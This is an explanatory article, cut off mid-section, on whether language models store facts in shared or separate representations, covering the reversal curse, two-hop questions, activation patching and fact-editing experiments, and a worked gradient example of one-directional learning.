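# Whether language models store facts in disconnected circuits, and what follows for reasoning and reliability

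## What it means for a fact to be stored in one place or in several

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During training it learns many facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. These facts are somehow stored in the very long list of numbers that training produces, and an engineer can't look one up as they could in a table. The model might have one record of a fact that it uses for every purpose, or several records with no link between them. Researchers have to find out which by experiment.

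Whether a fact is stored in one place or in several matters because a model can complete a sentence with a fact and then fail to use the same fact when the question comes in another form. The best-known case is the reversal curse, in which a model trained only on "A is B" fails to produce A when given B. Such a failure has two possible explanations, which can be indistinguishable from the model's outputs alone. The model may hold separate entries, distinct stored associations for different uses of one fact, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. Or it may hold a shared representation, one internal pattern that several computations use but only some questions activate.

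In this literature, a fact is usually a link between a source entity, a relation and a target entity, such as (France, capital, Paris). If the training text was "The capital of France is Paris", then "The capital of France is" is a forward question, because it gives the first entity and leaves the second to be filled in. "Paris is the capital of" is a reverse question.

### Predicting the next token

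Language models are trained by next-token prediction. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make that token slightly more probable. This procedure has no separate step for learning facts. "Paris" becomes more probable after "The capital of France is" because that reduces the error on that sentence. The error does not depend on what the model would produce after "Paris is the capital of".

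Once training ends, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, which is called fine-tuning. Each run of the model yields one token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a run can draw only on the weights and the text in the prompt. An answer shows knowledge in the weights only if the model couldn't have copied it from the prompt, so a test of stored facts has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

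A model that reasons in writing before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought, can copy a fact from one source, its weights, into the other, the text it reads. Every token the model writes becomes part of the text for the next run, so it can then use the written fact like any other text.

### One prompt on its way through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers depending on the model, and each layer adds something to it. With the technical details left out, the rule for one position in the text is

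new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and only from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works on a single position. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading its arithmetic that has shaped the whole discussion of stored facts. With x for the incoming vector, the output is

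MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the layer measures how well x matches it. The function f turns the matches into weights, typically by setting negative matches to zero. Each row of V is a value, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's weight. On this reading, a key responds to a pattern in the text so far, and its value pushes the prediction towards certain tokens.

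Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe how a model completes a prompt such as "The capital of France is", based on experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small by present standards. At the position of "France", the vector at first encodes little more than the word itself. The early MLP layers add information associated with France, including Paris. Meanwhile, attention heads carry the relation, "capital of", to the last position, "is", where the model makes its prediction. In the upper layers, other attention heads copy the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched "France" vector to the last position. The unembedding then converts the final vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest score.

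In the reverse question, "Paris is the capital of", the enrichment starts from "Paris". A memory whose key responds to France and whose value favours "Paris" does not directly help, because a key-value memory runs from key to value. The model needs either a second memory that runs from Paris to France or a mechanism for using the first one backwards.

A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as France. Researchers now usually study features rather than single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several ways in which the model represents it. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for one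 behaviour of the model. An intervention is a change that researchers make to the internal activity during a run to see what it causes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, researchers save the activity at one layer and position while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", put it in the same place while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

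### Three things "disconnected" can mean

People who call a model's facts disconnected may have quite different things in mind.

*The direction claim* is that a model stores the two directions of a fact separately. It has a link from France to Paris and, if it has learned one, a separate link from Paris to France. The claim is about these links, not about how the model represents the entities. A model might use the same internal pattern for Paris in both directions and still have two one-way links, one leading to that pattern and one leading from it.

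*The judging claim* is that models use separate mechanisms to produce a fact and to judge a statement of it. One part of the model supplies "Paris", and another part, with its own record, determines whether "The capital of France is Paris" is true. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) follows this sort of judgement through a model, using statements about the colour of bananas. In an ordinary database, by contrast, every query about a fact goes back to a "single source of truth", a term used in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026).

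*The joining claim* is that the model cannot combine two stored facts inside one pass through its layers. The test is a two-hop question. Elhelo and colleagues give the example of the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis. The model has to get from the oasis to Egypt, and from Egypt to Cairo, and the question never mentions Egypt, the bridge entity. (The Eiffel Tower would make a poor example here. It turns up next to the word "Paris" so often that a model could answer without going through France at all.)

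A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Suppose a model stores the link from France to Paris and the link from Paris to France in different weights, but uses the France-to-Paris link both to complete "The capital of France is" and to judge whether the full sentence is true. The direction claim is then true of that model, but the judging claim is false. Or suppose a model uses the same record for every use of a fact, but the layers that turn a country into its capital come early, and the model identifies "Egypt" only in later layers. Information never flows back to an earlier layer within a single run, so this model would fail the two-hop question even though its storage isn't fragmented. It might well succeed if it wrote "Egypt" first, because the early layers could then process that word in the next run.

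### What each answer predicts

Researchers test these claims in three main ways. They can fine-tune the model on a new fact in only one form, then ask for it in another. They can swap an internal pattern during a run, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Or they can edit a stored fact by making a small change to the weights, meant to replace one answer with another. The table shows what should happen in each case. It uses an invented country, Quellia, and its invented capital, Dorvan, because only an invented fact is sure to be new to the model.

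| Claim | Test | A shared representation predicts | Separate entries predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Teach "The capital of Quellia is Dorvan" | The model also completes "Dorvan is the capital of" | It completes only the order it saw in training |
| Direction | Swap the activity of the components that supply "Paris" for France | The answer to "Paris is the capital of" changes too | The reverse answer stays as it was |
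| Direction | Edit the capital of France to Lyon | "Lyon is the capital of" now leads to France | "Paris is the capital of" still leads to France |
| Judging | Teach the capital of Quellia through sentences to complete | The model also tells true statements about it from false ones | It completes the sentence but judges at chance |
| Judging | Swap the pattern for France's capital with the one for Italy's | The completion becomes Rome, and "The capital of France is Paris" now counts as false | The completion changes and the verdict does not |
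| Judging | Edit the capital of France to Lyon | The model rates "The capital of France is Lyon" as true | It writes "Lyon" and still rates the sentence as false |
| Joining | Teach that an invented oasis lies in Egypt | The model names Cairo as the capital of the oasis's country, with no written steps | It answers each half and fails the whole until it writes out the bridge |
| Joining | Swap the pattern for Egypt with the one for France midway through the oasis question | The answer moves from Cairo to Paris | No pattern for Egypt has any hold on the answer |
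| Joining | Edit the capital of Egypt to Alexandria | The answer to the oasis question becomes Alexandria | It does not follow the edit |

In the last row, a model might still answer "Cairo". It would then be storing the whole answer as an additional entry that links the oasis directly to the city.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, allow for a scale between these pure cases. They use "compartmentalization" for any case in which a model treats several presentations of the same underlying structure as partly or completely distinct. At the extreme, the model learns the structure independently for each presentation and stores a separate copy each time. If one presentation makes up only a share ε of the training data, and the model learns nothing from the rest that helps with it, the model could need as much as 1/ε times the data to learn the structure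 in that form. For a language that makes up one per cent of the text, that could mean a hundred times the total. The copies would also compete for the model's limited capacity.

### Spread out is not the same as disconnected

A fact can involve hundreds of components and still be a single fact in every sense that matters here, so the size and messiness of these models don't show that their facts are fragmented. In the formula for the MLP layer, the output is a sum over many memories. The residual stream adds these sums across all the layers, and a later attention head reads the total. If the total contains one pattern for "Paris", and completion, judgement and further reasoning all use that pattern, the representation is shared.

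A model may store a fact twice so that either copy can be used to answer any question about it. Elhelo and colleagues distinguish this redundancy from storage by task, in which each record works for just one kind of question. Only storage by task amounts to separate entries.

"Stored" can also refer to either the weights or the activity during a run, and the answer need not be the same for both. Two sets of weights, one that responds to English text and one that responds to French, could each write the identical pattern for Paris into the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a common format of this kind would be useful because the model could write an intermediate result once and many processes could read it. In the Paris example, editing the English weights would leave answers in French unchanged, while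 swapping the common pattern would change answers in both languages. Two experiments on one model could therefore correctly support different answers, one that the fact is stored separately in the weights and the other that its representation is shared during a run.

### How much each kind of evidence can show

Elhelo and colleagues make the logic of the teaching test precise by following a model through its training. Let E(f, t) be the point in training at which the model first retrieves fact f reliably on task t. If all tasks draw on one store, then

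E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other tasks), E(t) )

where E(f, other tasks) is the point at which the fact first appears on any other task, and E(t) the point at which the model becomes competent at task t in general. In words: once the model has the fact and can do the task, it should be able to do the task with that fact. The condition of competence matters, because a model that cannot handle true-or-false questions at all will fail them for reasons that have nothing to do with storage. The test is lopsided, too. Success on both tasks is weak evidence for a common store, since the model may have learned the fact twice. Failure is evidence against one. Even so, it leaves open that the fact sits in a form every task could use and that the route from one kind of question to it is missing. Encoding, whether the model can reproduce a fact in its original context, and recall, whether it can produce the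 fact when asked in other ways, can come apart, and behaviour alone does not settle which of the two has failed.

Looking for the missing route requires examining the model's internal activity. Patterns are easy to read from that activity, but the model may not use them, so swapping activity between runs gives stronger evidence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains what a swap can and cannot establish. Putting activity from an intact run into a spoiled one shows whether that activity is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while putting spoiled activity into an intact run shows whether the original activity was *necessary*. If a model has two interchangeable copies of a fact, spoiling either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither copy mattered. Some models also have backup components that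 take over when others fail.

The choice of prompts also limits the result. Swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that process the landmark, while swapping between a sentence and its Italian translation finds the parts that process the language. Neither experiment supports conclusions about untested prompts. A swap just before the output will change the answer in any model, because at that point it replaces the answer itself. A swap is more informative about sharing if it changes the answers to several questions at once, each in the appropriate way, such as to Rome for the capital and to Italian for the language.

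Showing that a fact is stored in separate entries takes stronger evidence than showing that some set of components matters for one use of the fact. Elhelo and colleagues require the set to be necessary, sufficient and *specific*, meaning that removing the set leaves the same fact intact on other tasks and other facts intact on the same task.

Edits are hard to interpret. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual checks, which are whether the new answer appears, whether it survives a paraphrase of the prompt, and whether neighbouring facts stay the same (an edit to the location of Paris should not change that of Marseille). None of these checks involves a reverse question, a judgement or a two-hop question, so an edit can pass them all without showing whether the fact was stored in one place or several. The paper also points out that a successful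 edit does not show that the same change was impossible elsewhere in the network. The new weights may override the old record without erasing it. An edit that fails to carry over to the reverse question is also ambiguous, because the two directions may have been separate all along, or the edit may have added a one-way link on top of a shared record.

Researchers can also try to trace a whole computation. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) does this by replacing the MLP layers with more interpretable components and graphing the steps that lead to an answer. Comparing the graph for a completion with the graph for a judgement can show whether both use the same features. But the replacements only approximate the original layers. If the graphs share features and a swap in the original model confirms them, that is good evidence that the model uses those features for both tasks. If the graphs share none,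 the approximation may have missed features that the model does share.

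## Teaching models new facts and testing them in other forms

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the direction claim in *The Reversal Curse* by teaching models facts about invented celebrities in one order and asking for them in the other.

### Invented celebrities

The researchers had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and divided the resulting facts into three groups of thirty. The name always came first in one group and the description in another, while the third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. They never tested the facts in the third group, which they included to show the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had thirty paraphrases per order, making 3,600 short documents in all, and no document mentioned more than one celebrity. They then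 fine-tuned GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and tested it with wordings that were not in the training documents.

The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did well when the question kept the order of training. It gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time for facts taught description first, and the right description 50.0 per cent of the time for facts taught name first. The second score is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. When the question reversed the order, the scores fell to 0.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively.

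A model with zero accuracy might still have learned a weak link from the description back to the name, one that makes the right name likelier than other names but not likely enough to be given as the answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and none of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. In eleven of them, the right name was slightly less likely than the random one. This is better evidence for the direction claim than the accuracy scores, because a shared link that the question could reach at all should have made the right name at least slightly likelier.

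None of the changes the researchers tried affected the results on the reverse questions. Results were similar across model sizes, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family failed in the same way. The researchers also trained the smallest GPT-3 on 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each fact. The paraphrases varied the wording but not which part of the fact came first. On description-first facts, the model's accuracy was 99.9 per cent when the questions followed the training order and 0.0 per cent when they reversed it.

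The failure also went beyond names and descriptions. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama models on instructions that paired a question with an answer. The models later gave the prescribed answer over 80 per cent of the time when the instruction named the question first ("Answer this question with that answer"), but less than 7 per cent of the time when it named the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question").

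### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that a model had learned in its ordinary training. They took the thousand most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for their parents. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It found the child for 33 per cent of the pairs, even though the researchers counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. That 33 per cent covers only facts that GPT-4 had already produced in the other order, whereas the 79 per cent covers all the parents they asked about.

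This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning test, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They suspect that the text more often starts from the star than from the mother, but they could not check. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could have suppressed some answers. To rule that out, they repeated the test on Llama models without such training, and all of them were much better at finding the parent than the child. In a post presenting the paper, Berglund and colleagues noted that GPT-4 sometimes got the Cruise example right with a different prompt, but they expected it to fail reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's. The scores are for 2023 models, and researchers have since tested much newer ones on reverse questions.

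### When a question can reach a memorised fact

Fine-tuning adds facts to a model already trained on a large part of the internet. Controlling everything in a model's training data requires training it from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this in *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.1, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had therefore been trained on the biographies of everyone in the test, but not on any questions about them.

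In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order. The model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. But after fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the untested half. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, with 33 per cent correct. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

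Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the text. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. Five wordings in a fixed order gave 41 per cent, and one wording in five shuffled orders gave 70 per cent. Shuffling a single biography once lowered accuracy slightly, to 4.4 per cent. The facts and the model's design were the same throughout. In the basic version, the model had encoded the facts almost perfectly but could recall almost none of them.

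To find out why, they used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. They applied the probes just before each attribute in a biography and tried to read all six attributes at each point. In the basic version, a probe could identify the employer about 2 per cent of the time just before the preceding attribute, and almost always just before the employer's name. The model seemed to have tied the employer to the text leading up to it, as if it had learned that whoever was born on this date and studied at that university works at Meta. With varied and shuffled biographies, the probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly at the first point, before the text had given any of them.

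A second kind of probe received only the person's name. Across training sets, the accuracy of these probes closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions, although a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. Training on varied wording seems to link an attribute to the name itself, so the model can retrieve it when a question contains the name.

A model can therefore store a fact so separately that it can use the fact only in the passage where it learned it. Whether this happens depends on the training text as well as the transformer design, and text about other people can make a difference. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4 to 86.8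 per cent. The extra text had to resemble the biographies, since text from Wikipedia and books did not help.

Mixing the questions into training from the start also worked, giving 86.6 per cent accuracy with one biography per person. The model learned from the questions first and only later connected what it had learned to the biographies. A BERT-style model, which reads a passage in both directions and fills in missing words, did not solve the problem. It tended to link the parts of an attribute to each other, such as "Bellevue" to "WA", rather than to the person.

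### Using a fact without writing it down

In part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li started with a model that answered direct questions about birth dates almost perfectly and about majors correctly 98 per cent of the time. They wanted to see whether it could use those facts in other ways.

A model might give a full birth date correctly but do badly when asked for the year alone. Dates in the biographies appeared as month, day and year, and the model apparently had to write the month and day before it could give the year. Similarly, a model trained on biographies that presented facts in a fixed order could give a person's employer and then the city of work, but did badly when it had to give the city first.

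The main tests asked for a simple operation on one attribute, such as whether a person was born in an even month or whether one person was born in a later month than another. For majors, the researchers gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked about the scores. They trained one model to answer directly and another on a mixture in which half of the examples wrote out the attribute before the answer, as in "October; September. No." They tested the second model both with and without the written step. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on people who were not among the 50,000 in the fine-tuning questions.

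| Task | Guessing | Trained and tested without the written step | Trained with it, tested without | Trained and tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Luckiness of the major, modulo 5 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

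The model eventually learned to say directly whether a month was even or odd, but it needed far more examples than a task with only twelve months should require. After training on 10,000 people, its accuracy was still 75.9 per cent. It barely learned the task with 100 majors. In a larger version of the experiment, accuracy at comparing majors was hardly above guessing even after 2.5 million training examples. Training with the written step did not help much when the model had to answer without it, and neither did extra practice at stating the attributes.

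The luckiness questions are close to two-hop questions. The biographies link a person to a major, and the model has to learn the link from the major to its score during fine-tuning. The question names only the person, so the major is the bridge entity. The model fails unless it first writes out the major, as the joining claim predicts. This doesn't establish that fragmented storage causes the failure, because the major may instead become available too late in the forward pass, like Egypt in the oasis question. The name-only probes in part 3.1 can't rule this out because they read only the last layer.

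Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in GPT-4 when they asked it to compare the birth dates of real people born between 1900 and 1950. It was right 71.1 per cent of the time, and only 52.3 per cent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1910, although it could state the individual dates almost without error.

### Searching from the attributes to the name

The researchers also tested whether the same models could identify a person from a description. In the easiest version, they gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name, but accuracy was near zero. It stayed near zero when they mixed these questions into training from the start, and when they used bigger models and a dataset fifty times as large. Using five varied biographies per person, which had raised forward recall from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent, did not help either.

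In one of these training sets, every sentence in a biography began with the person's full name, so the name in the second sentence came after the attribute in the first. Inverse search still failed, probably because the model could copy the name from the start of the passage and never had to work it out from the attributes. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the first appearance of the name to a later sentence, so that the model had to predict it from what came before. This fits a more recent finding in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) that reversal requires training in which the model has to predict the source entity.

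In GPT-4 the contrast was just as large for memorised text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. With Bible verses, it had stored the preceding verse but lacked a direct way to recall it, so it could only reach it by writing out intermediate steps. It recalled the number of the given verse, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. Both recall steps followed an order common in its training text, because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses.

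### The same facts in the prompt

All these failures concern knowledge stored in the weights. GPT-3 could reverse a fact given in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" in the prompt, along with a few worked examples, and asked for the reverse, every version they tested was right every time except the smallest, with 350 million parameters, which scored 96.7 per cent for one of the two orders.

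In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison systematically, giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or as text in the prompt. One of their datasets was the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, for which the model had to choose the right name from four options. It chose almost perfectly with the whole dataset in the prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning.

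A score of zero is well below the 25 per cent that guessing would give. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever description the question contained. Fine-tuning had taught it which names belong at the end of a sentence, and the right answers had only appeared at the beginning. Part of the failure was therefore a preference for other names, so the score does not measure how much of the reverse link is missing.

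On a dataset of nonsense comparisons, putting the training text in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but the gap was smaller. The training text might contain "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that made-up words interfere with reasoning over a long prompt. If so, the prompt's advantage may be larger for realistic facts.

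One exception came from a richer dataset of 2,200 short articles, which described the properties and relations of 110 categories of animals and objects, using invented words in place of the real ones. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model answered some reverse questions correctly, at a rate above chance, probably because the surrounding facts offered another way to reach the answer. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can get from eagles to birds by association, without reversing the first statement. All of these results come from one model, though other researchers had already seen both the failure after fine-tuning and the success when the facts were in the prompt in several other models.

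### Latent learning

Several of the same researchers then proposed a broader account in *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from experiments on rats that began in 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water in a maze, and when they were put back in the maze hungry, they headed straight for the food. They had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly fail to do this. The models learn what the current task requires, and they later use it only when a new task cues it directly or by association.

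The account can be put more exactly. Let x be a text, t a question about it and f(x, t) the answer. Training shows the model sequences of the form

[x, t, f(x, t)]

Suppose there is another question, t′, of a kind that the model has learned to answer from other examples. The claim is that training on the sequence with t will not in general store the answer to t′ in a usable form, even if the model could answer t′ with x in front of it. In their example, x is "Plato taught Aristotle", t is "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ is "Who taught Aristotle?" The prediction covers four cases:

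| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

Lampinen and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch. One dataset stated 20,000 relations between invented entities in the forward direction, and all but 200 of them in reverse as well. Some documents also showed a relation and its reverse side by side. The model could reverse a relation given in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero on the reverse of the 200 relations it had seen only in the forward direction, which a shortage of reversal examples can't explain.

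Another dataset shows that the problem extends beyond word order. It contained thousands of codebooks, each assigning an output symbol to each of forty input symbols. Some documents set out a codebook in full, and others used one to encode a message. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some of the symbols out of all the encoding examples but kept them in the definitions. The model learned to recite the definitions, but it could encode the missing symbols only when the definition was in the prompt. The definition and the encoding task both run from the input symbol to the output symbol, so the direction claim doesn't explain this failure. It looks more like the model stored the pairs separately for each task.

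The model performed very well on both datasets when the researchers placed the relevant training document in the prompt among some irrelevant ones. This worked well only if training had included documents that gave the model practice in using information from earlier in the same text. Without such practice, it scored only about 12 per cent on the missing reversals. The researchers then returned to the dataset of animals and objects to examine the role of association. Even the ordinary model handled reversals fairly well when the data contained strong associative cues, but its performance fell when they weakened the cues.

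Lampinen and colleagues accept that training sometimes carries over to new tasks. They cite earlier experiments in which a model that had read "the Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and, in a separate document, "Latent AI makes Pangolin" would answer in German when told to act as Latent's assistant. They think associations may be enough to explain such cases, where success rates are usually low. They leave it to future work to establish when training carries over and when it does not.

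### Word order or the meaning of "father"

A model might fail on reverse questions because it has not learned that "father of" and "son of" are inverses, or because it has learned this but can't retrieve the fact in that order. Most reversal tests change the order of the entities and the relation at the same time, so a failure could have either cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two causes.

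The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. For most families, the text stated each relation both ways, as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For a test group, it included only the first statement. The researchers could then ask two questions about a test family. "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to infer the inverse relation but keeps the trained order, with A given and B as the answer. "Who is the father of B?" repeats the trained relation but reverses the order.

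In suitable training conditions, accuracy on the inferred fact exceeded 95 per cent, while accuracy on the stated fact, asked in reverse order, peaked at around 50 per cent. The model did better on the inferred fact because it came in the right order, even though the training text never included it and repeated the stated fact many times. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap between the orders, although they have no inverse word to learn. The gap nearly disappeared for people's jobs, where the training text used both "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef". Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main cause is order rather than a lack of understanding.

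This supports the direction claim. The model's rule for "son" was general enough to apply to a fact about A and B, so it is not tied to individual facts. But the model could apply the rule to the link from A to B far more easily than it could retrieve A from B.

The 50 per cent is also much higher than the near-zero scores of the other studies, possibly because each paragraph described a small family in shuffled sentences, so a child's name sometimes came before the father's. Accuracy on the inferred facts fell below 5 per cent when the researchers increased the number of training families to 200,000 without enlarging the model. They attribute this to a lack of capacity for all the names, since deeper models recovered much of the loss, while the ability to apply the rule to new names given in the prompt kept improving. They also repeated part of the work on an already trained GPT-2, but did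 not test it for the gap between forward and reverse questions.

### What "A is B" implies

Critics of the 2023 result objected that "A is B" often does not imply "B is A". For example, "Paris is beautiful" does not mean that "beautiful" is Paris. A reader commenting on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suggested that models have trouble distinguishing whether "is" expresses identity or membership of a class. If so, it makes sense for a model not to reverse every such sentence.

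The objection has some force against the way Berglund and colleagues first presented their finding. The original abstract called it a basic failure of logical deduction, and a later version drops that phrase. In the paper they concede that a model learns to predict what people would write and not what is true, so it might have inferred "B is A" without producing it. Their more careful claim is about probability. If a body of text contains "n is d", for a name n and a description d, then

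P("d is n") > P("d′ is n′")

where d′ and n′ are a description and a name from the same text, paired at random. People vary the order of their sentences, and a good predictor of text should pick up on that. GPT-3 did not, as the comparison of log-probabilities showed.

Ambiguity can't explain all the experiments, however. Each invented description picked out one person, as "the director of" a particular work does. Other studies used relations that leave no doubt about the reverse, such as "more dangerous than" or "father of", or gave six attributes and asked who had them. Models also reversed the same sentences without trouble when they appeared in the prompt, so the models had interpreted "is" correctly.

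### Fine-tuning sets and real training text

A more serious objection is that training on a few thousand short documents is a poor substitute for pretraining, in which facts appear in many forms and alongside many related facts. Fine-tuning also changes an already trained model quickly, using a narrow set of material, and might store facts differently than pretraining does.

Allen-Zhu and Li, Lampinen and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all trained models from scratch and found the reversal problem with facts learned during that initial training. Some evidence also comes from realistic pretraining. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual training documents contribute to a given output in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Documents that matched the order of the prompt had far more influence than documents with the order reversed,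 and the same held for translation between English and Mandarin. The method relies on several approximations, and the models were private.

Only some kinds of variety in the training text help a model answer reverse questions. New wordings and shuffled sentences make a fact available to forward questions, but they don't help with reverse questions unless some of the text makes the model predict the first entity from the second. Related facts can help by providing an indirect route to the answer, as with the animals and objects. Real training text contains all of these, in unknown proportions for each fact. Berglund and colleagues expect this to hide the reversal curse for facts that people write about often and in both orders, but not for the many facts that people rarely write in reverse order. A correct reverse answer about a famous fact is therefore weak evidence that the model has a link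 shared by both directions.

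## Why next-token training links facts in one direction, and whether other training joins the two

Within months of the first reversal experiments, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) proposed next-token prediction as a cause, because training on "a then b" raises the probability of b given a but doesn't guarantee a higher probability of a given b. This explanation is incomplete because training on one text usually changes how a model handles other texts too, so the model might still have stored the fact in a form that worked in both directions. A single training step in a very small model shows why it need not do so.

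### One training step in numbers

Suppose a model reads one word and predicts the next. It looks up a vector x for the word it reads and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary:

scores = Wx

A function called softmax turns the scores into a list of probabilities, p. If the text goes "a then b", one training step changes W by

ΔW = η(e_b − p)x_aᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and e_b is a list with a 1 for b and a 0 for every other word. The next time the model reads a, the score of b is higher and all the other scores are lower. When the model reads b instead, the same change to W alters the scores by

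ΔW x_b = η(x_a · x_b)(e_b − p)

The factor x_a · x_b measures how much the input vectors of a and b overlap. If they don't overlap, the scores for input b don't change. If they overlap positively, part of what the model learned for input a carries over to input b. Because the model learned to predict b, the score of b rises and the score of a falls.

Take a vocabulary of four words: Quellia, its capital Dorvan, and two unrelated words. All scores start at zero, so each word has a probability of 25 per cent. Let η be 1, let every input vector have length 1, and let the overlap between Quellia and Dorvan be 0.5. One step on "Quellia, Dorvan" has these effects:

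| Predicted word | Score change after "Quellia" | New probability | Score change after "Dorvan" | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorvan | +0.75 | 47.5% | +0.375 | 35.5% |
| Quellia | −0.25 | 17.5% | −0.125 | 21.5% |
| Each unrelated word | −0.25 | 17.5% | −0.125 | 21.5% |

More training on the same pair makes the reverse answer even less likely. By the time the model gives Dorvan a 99 per cent probability after "Quellia", it gives Quellia about 5 per cent after "Dorvan". A negative overlap would raise Quellia's score slightly, but it would raise the scores of unrelated words by the same amount. In every case, Quellia ends up only as likely as words unrelated to Dorvan. Similarly, when Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-3 reverse questions, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

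### From one step to a whole training run

The example leaves out other facts. A real model sees many facts in both orders and might learn from them that facts can be reversed. To allow for this, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, used training data that gave most pairs in both orders and the rest in only one, and tracked the weights throughout training.

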